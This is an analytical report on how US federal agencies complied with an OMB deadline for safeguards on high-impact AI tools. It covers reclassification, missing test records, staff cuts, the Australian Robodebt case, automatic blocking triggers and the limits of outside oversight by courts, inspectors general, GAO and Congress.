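| State | Retired one pilot; gave no information on appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact; had not finished the safeguards for another |
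| Energy | Reclassified two uses as not high-impact; waived independent review for a third use |
| General Services Administration | Ended no uses; published an inventory without risk levels |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Posted no updated inventory |

Agencies had a year's notice, and the previous administration had introduced similar safeguards in March 2024. Yet before the deadline the FBI, part of the Justice Department, had not completed an impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ says AI use cases grew nearly 31% in 2025*. FedScoop reported no penalty for any agency that was late.

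Downgrading a tool from high-impact is the easiest way to comply, because the agency only has to explain why the tool's output is not a principal basis for decisions. If the tool stays high-impact, the agency has to put all the required safeguards in place. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* found that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) labelled just two of its nearly 450 uses high-impact, compared with 23% of uses at Homeland Security and 59% at Veterans Affairs. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained that the published justifications were only two sentences long.

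Some downgrades are probably right. The two uses that Energy reclassified were Microsoft office assistants at a national laboratory, and it is hard to see how they could be a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. But outsiders can't tell whether a downgrade is a correction or an evasion when they have only two sentences to go on.

Relabelling is easy, which may also explain why agencies hardly use waivers. A waiver needs a risk assessment, a report to OMB and yearly renewal. In autumn 2025, FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* examined about 20 agency compliance plans, and none confirmed an approved waiver. Energy's waiver in April covered a document search tool that the department had already classed as not high-impact, so the tool probably didn't need one.

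Homeland Security updated its inventory in July, more than three months late. The update filled in most of the missing safeguard information, but FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* also found several unexplained changes. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard information it had published. Ten months after a licence-plate tool became operational, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved it back to pilot status, which can exempt it from the full safeguards.

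ICE also disclosed that it had been using a high-impact translation tool since June 2025, although the January inventory listed the tool as not yet deployed. Officers use it in immigration interviews. For about a year, anyone who relied on the inventory would have had no reason to ask how well the tool handled a particular language.

### Missing paperwork and poor performance

The deadline tested whether agencies had safeguards in place, but the public learned little from it about whether the tools worked. Veterans Affairs could complete all the entries for a tool that fails in 12% of cases of one type, while an accurate tool could have to stop because nobody had set up an appeal process.

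None of the retirements that FedScoop described came with a published failure rate. One of the retired tools was the Hurricane Score, which ICE had used since February 2019 to rate from one to five how likely a person was to abscond while an immigration case was pending. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed that it hadn't helped in the way ICE intended, but FedScoop reported no official reason for the retirement. ICE would have had good reason to re-examine past decisions about certain people if it had found that the scores were unreliable for them, but not if it had merely replaced the software.

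Labor said it had paused or ended any use that "did not meet federal standards", which could mean that the documentation fell short or that the system performed poorly. An inventory could make this clear if agencies chose a reason for each retired use from a short list, such as missing safeguards, poor results, cost or lack of use.

### Missing records

An agency can't act on a bad result that nobody recorded. In September 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, reported on five of the agency's AI uses. Only one had documents describing how staff had tested it (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*). IRS managers said they had checked the data for their AI uses but had not prioritised documenting or standardising the checks.

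Five cases are too few to show how common the problem is. Even if TIGTA had chosen them at random, the 95% interval for the share without test documents would run from 38% to 96%. The IRS accepted the findings and said it would complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after the deadline. OMB's rule required any high-impact use without an assessment to stop in April unless it had a waiver or was an exempt pilot.

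Missing test records also make later findings harder to interpret. If the claims office had tested type E summaries before launch but kept no results, it couldn't tell whether the 12% failure rate was new. A supplier could blame harder cases, and nobody could check that claim without the old files and marks.

Records can also be wrong. CPA Practice Advisor's *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* reports that TIGTA reviewed the statistics on an IRS chat service and found that they showed one employee handling 603 live chats at once, although the system allows only three. Managers had been using the statistics to track changes in the service without checking their accuracy.

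Some tools never appear in the inventory. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the IRS had omitted several AI tools that help build criminal cases. A tool for spotting possible insider threats did not appear in the inventory until June 2025, more than two and a half years after work on it began.

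### Too few people to check

Quality reviews need people who know how a case should have been decided, and agencies are often short of them. GAO found that the IRS unit that does much of the agency's AI work lost 63 employees who had spent at least some of their time on AI. Total IRS staffing is still in line with historical levels, but Heckman (2026) reports in *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities* that the cuts happened quickly and removed many experienced employees.

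FedScoop reports that an IRS official told GAO that a model for choosing tax returns to audit might be shelved because there may be nobody left to do the audits. The model would then go out of use without any finding that it was faulty. Fewer audits would also give the IRS fewer reference answers, making it harder to tell whether its remaining models work.

At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staffing cuts, saying "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI agents with minimal privileges to do the work and report back, with continuous monitoring of networks. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection favoured keeping humans involved at the same event. Rojas works in IT security, so his remark is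 weak evidence about benefits or immigration casework, but network monitoring can't detect a fact missing from a summary.

Cutting reviews saves staff time but makes failures much harder to detect. The claims office reads 1,000 files a year, 200 of each type, which takes 750 hours at 45 minutes a file. If it read only 250 files, 50 of each type, it would save about 560 hours. But its chance of detecting a 12% failure rate in type E, at the same 1% significance level, would fall from about 89% to 25%. The office could still tell auditors that it has a monitoring programme, even though it would usually miss a problem of this size.

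### Pressure to clear backlogs

The agencies with the longest queues have the strongest reasons to use AI and to keep using it after a bad result. A manager who withdraws a tool will see the queue grow within weeks, while a wrong refusal may come to light a year later, on appeal, or never. When British police raised their face-matching threshold, forces soon complained about lost leads, but innocent people whose photographs no longer came up as matches had no way of knowing that the change had affected them.

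A backlog can also affect safeguards, as one HHS tool shows. The Office of Refugee Resettlement, which looks after migrant children who arrive without a parent, receives hundreds of forms a day raising concerns about the safety of children it has released. It blamed its backlog on a staff shortage. HHS's 2024 inventory listed an AI tool that would review the forms and recommend which to prioritise, and HHS put it in a category that required extra safeguards. The 2025 inventory lists a very similar tool but does not mention prioritising, and HHS determined that this tool was not high-impact.

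If the tool now only extracts details from the forms and checks whether the forms are complete, a lower classification is defensible. But staff who are behind by thousands of forms may well open the complete ones first, and the tool would then affect which child gets help. HHS could check this by comparing how soon staff open forms the tool marks complete with how soon they open those it marks incomplete. The staff shortage that led HHS to adopt the tool also makes it harder to spare someone for this comparison.

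### Information that suppliers hold

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that all five agencies it examined had difficulty protecting government data and intellectual property rights when buying AI, testing the AI early, and evaluating it continuously. Four weren't systematically collecting lessons from their purchases, so if an agency discovers too late that its contract gives it no access to test results, it is unlikely to warn the next buyer.

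The General Services Administration's new contract clause helps only partly. It requires suppliers to provide, on request, documentation and testing methods tied to "unbiased AI principles", but the final text no longer lists those principles (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). So a supplier might argue that an agency's request for failure rates on scanned forms is unrelated to the principles.

The claims office has the interviews and the summaries, so it can find the 12% failure rate even if the supplier keeps the model secret. Secrecy is a better excuse for not knowing the cause, which the office may need the supplier's help to find, but the office can withhold the summaries in the meantime.

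### Findings that reach nobody who can act

The Small Business Administration (SBA) was supposed to have a board to govern its use of AI, but its inspector general reported in September 2026 that the board had never met (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). The agency had also left a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans out of its inventory. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact. SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent.

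With no working board, an analyst who found that the fraud model wrongly flagged one kind of business would have had no obvious place to report it. The managers who ran the pilot had already decided that the stricter rules did not apply. On paper, IRS policy addresses this problem by providing for a review of decisions that a presumed high-impact tool is not high-impact, with the power to override them.

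An agency may have a Chief AI Officer and still fail to act on an adverse finding. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, notes that some of these officers have dedicated staff and technical expertise, while others hold the post temporarily or alongside unrelated work. An officer who also runs all of an agency's computer systems may take months to read a report about 600 claims. The claims office could avoid this delay by sending type E results to the head of the unit that decides those claims and giving that person authority to impose a block immediately.

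### The official as the safeguard

Agencies often respond to criticism of a tool by pointing out that a person makes the decision. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) went further in its August 2026 memo on hiring. It argued that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the AI-assisted assessment. OPM wrote, in a passage Alder quotes, that the official's "independent review, evaluation, and adoption supply the decision's own justification".

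That argument is reasonable if the official does the review. But an agency that accepts it in advance can drop the monitoring required for high-impact AI, including the checks that could show whether officials review anything. Without those checks, the agency would count a hiring manager who spends 20 seconds on each AI assessment as an independent reviewer, just like one who reads every application.

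The agency should have to provide evidence before relying on this argument. For example, it could insert a few assessments with known errors into a training exercise that looks like ordinary work, and count how many of them officials correct. Officials who catch nine in ten are a real safeguard, but if they catch only three in ten, the tool has a large influence on the decision and the full protections should apply.

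### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known case of an agency continuing a practice after repeated rulings against it. The scheme was not decision-support AI, since it used automation without machine learning and raised many debts without an official examining the case. It is still relevant because its fault was in how it treated one type of case.

From 2015 the government compared the income that benefit claimants had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply other evidence, the system divided the annual income evenly across the period of employment in the tax records, often the whole year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in total, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. If the record covered the full year, averaging would give A$1,000 for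 each of the 26 fortnights. The person would have correctly reported no income while on benefits, but would seem to have hidden A$1,000 in each of those fortnights.

Averaging is roughly accurate for people with steady earnings but can be badly wrong for those with irregular work. A sensible restriction would have been to prohibit raising debts based on an average alone.

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that the government could not establish a debt in this way. He and other members later made similar rulings. The department generally accepted these rulings and did not appeal. Rulings at this level of the tribunal were unpublished and did not bind the department in other cases, so each one helped only one claimant. An appeal might have produced a public decision that applied more widely.

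Court challenges did not immediately stop the scheme. Madeleine Masterton challenged a debt in the Federal Court in 2019, but the government reduced it to zero before the court could rule on the scheme. In November 2019, two years and eight months after Carney's first ruling, the government conceded a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and stopped relying on averaging alone. A judge later found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

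The 2023 royal commission report on the scheme found that officials had received legal advice about the problem before the scheme began, and that the departments had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated in 2017. Critics therefore identified the problem correctly at several points, but none of them could both see the whole scheme and stop it. The scheme might have ended in 2017 if a rule had required the department to tell its minister and the Ombudsman about every tribunal loss on averaging, and to appeal or change its practice after the third.

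### Whether restrictions should be automatic

Such a rule is a trigger. Agencies disagree more about how much should happen without a human decision than about whether to have triggers. In the claims office, for instance, the software could block type E summaries as soon as the running likelihood ratio reached 20, or it could only email a manager.

The argument for an automatic block is that it holds up better under pressure. If the manager has to approve the block, any reason for delay keeps the tool in use, including the backlog, the next software update and the hope that another month of data will look better. If the block is automatic, people who want the summaries back have to make their case in writing. The agency also sets the rule before knowing which team or supplier it will hurt.

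False alarms are the most obvious objection. With the CUSUM chart described earlier, the office would get a false alarm about every 16 months across its five types. The cost depends heavily on which type it affects:

| Type | Claims a month | Staff hours if a false alarm blocks summaries for a month |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2,500 | 833 |
| B | 1,000 | 333 |
| C | 417 | 139 |
| D | 200 | 67 |
| E | 50 | 17 |

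The office could tolerate an unnecessary block every year for type E, but one false alarm for type A would cost about £25,000 at £30 an hour, and managers would soon want to abolish the trigger.

A temporary block with a rapid review deals with much of this. Five reviewers could read 50 fresh type A files in a day, and the office could lift the block if no more than three failed. A type with a true failure rate of 5% would pass this test 76% of the time, and a type with a rate of 12% would pass 13% of the time. If the process took two working days, the false alarm would require about 80 hours of extra casework and 38 hours of reviewing instead of 833 hours. Types that failed the quick test would get a longer review.

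People may also manipulate the measure. The office needs 19 failures in 200 to conclude that type E is worse than expected, and reviewers found 24. If they had known the threshold and excused six borderline errors as minor, the count would have been 18 and the office would not have acted. They could have done this without lying, because reviewers already disagree about which errors matter. The office can reduce the risk by hiding the running total from reviewers and having an outsider re-mark some of the summaries that passed.

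An agency may avoid checking how well its tool works if a bad result would switch the tool off. One response is to let missing evidence trigger a restriction too. For example, if the office completed fewer than 40 type E reviews in a quarter, the software would withhold the summaries until the office caught up. Under the April deadline, agencies likewise had to stop using high-impact AI if they couldn't document the safeguards, but the results show that an agency could escape this requirement by changing a tool's label. A trigger is harder to escape if it depends on facts that managers can't easily redefine, such as the number of interpreter invoices and completed reviews.

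The most serious objection is that withdrawing a tool can hurt the people it was meant to protect. Langevin describes REACH VET, a Veterans Affairs programme that uses a predictive model to identify veterans at high risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. Suppose reviewers found that the model missed many at-risk women. If its flags for women were blocked, clinicians would also fail to contact the women it had correctly identified. The trigger should instead require clinicians to screen women in another way while the agency repairs the model.

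Blocking summaries for a short time usually does little harm. In the earlier example, where officials made mistakes in 11% of claims without the summary and 9% with it, blocking type E for a month would add about one faulty decision. If officials would make mistakes in only 4% of claims without the summary, leaving it in place for a month would add two or three.

Automatic blocks therefore seem right for small case types where officials can do the work unaided and the office can reverse the block quickly. For large types, an automatic review within days is probably better than an automatic block, unless the early results are terrible. For tools that help find people in danger, the trigger should add protection for them. Direct evidence on these points is scarce because agencies have rarely published both their triggers and what happened when a result crossed one.

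### What outsiders can see and order

If an agency won't restrict its own tool, an outside body may have to force it to. No outside body has all three things this requires: complete information, the power to give orders, and the staff to check compliance.

| Body | What it can see | What it can order | How it follows up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Evidence that the parties produce | Binding orders in the cases before them | Usually only when someone returns to court |
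| Inspectors general | Internal records and staff at one agency | Nothing; they make recommendations | They keep a recommendation open until the agency shows it has acted |
| GAO | Records and staff across many agencies | Nothing; it makes recommendations | It tracks its recommendations and reports to Congress |
| Congress | What agencies and auditors disclose, and evidence it can compel | New laws and conditions on funding, with enough votes | Hearings and reporting duties |

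Courts have the strongest powers but depend on someone bringing a case. A claimant who doesn't know that an official used an AI summary is unlikely to challenge it. The agency can also settle individual cases before a judge rules on the practice, as the Australian government did with Masterton. A federal court kept the power to enforce the Detroit police settlement for four years, which avoided the usual problem with follow-up.

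Inspectors general can see much more, and they don't have to wait for a complaint. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) sits within the Treasury Department but operates independently, according to its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025). It interviewed the IRS's managers and data scientists and asked for their test documents, which a taxpayer would struggle to get. However, it could only recommend that the IRS follow OMB's rules.

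Agencies often accept recommendations, which is easy to do. The IRS agreed to all eight in GAO's March report, and the SBA agreed to all six from its inspector general. The inspector general considers the SBA's recommendations resolved because the two agree on what to do, but will close them only when the SBA provides evidence that it has acted. Closed recommendations are therefore better evidence of change than resolved ones, which may mean only that the agency has promised to act.

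Legislators can require an agency to follow a recommendation. MeriTalk's *SBA falls short on mandated AI disclosure, GAO warns* reports that the SBA published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2024, despite being required to, and produced its first in March 2026. After GAO criticised the agency in May, a House committee advanced a bill on its AI reporting. The bill, U.S. Congress' *Small Business Administration Artificial Intelligence Adoption Reporting Act of 2026* (2026), would require the SBA to carry out GAO's recommendations and produce a plan for doing so.

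Individual members of Congress have much less power. *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 more than two dozen House Democrats urged the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to pause an AI tool that gives aviation specialists a combined view of 200 data streams. Others asked GAO to investigate the tool's safety and performance measures. The letters could embarrass the FAA but could not force it to pause the tool. A GAO investigation can also be slow. GAO's audit of AI at the IRS took from April 2024 to March 2026, and during that time the IRS lost many of the people who worked on AI.

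These outside reviews have mostly examined inventories, policies and test documents. They can establish that an agency has no monitoring, but they rarely measure how often a tool fails in a particular type of case. An inspector general with access to the claims office's files could measure this by drawing 200 type E claims at random and having independent specialists compare each summary with the interview. At 45 minutes a file, this would take 150 hours. The inspector still couldn't order a block, but could publish the failure rate and return six months later to check whether officials were still reading the summaries.
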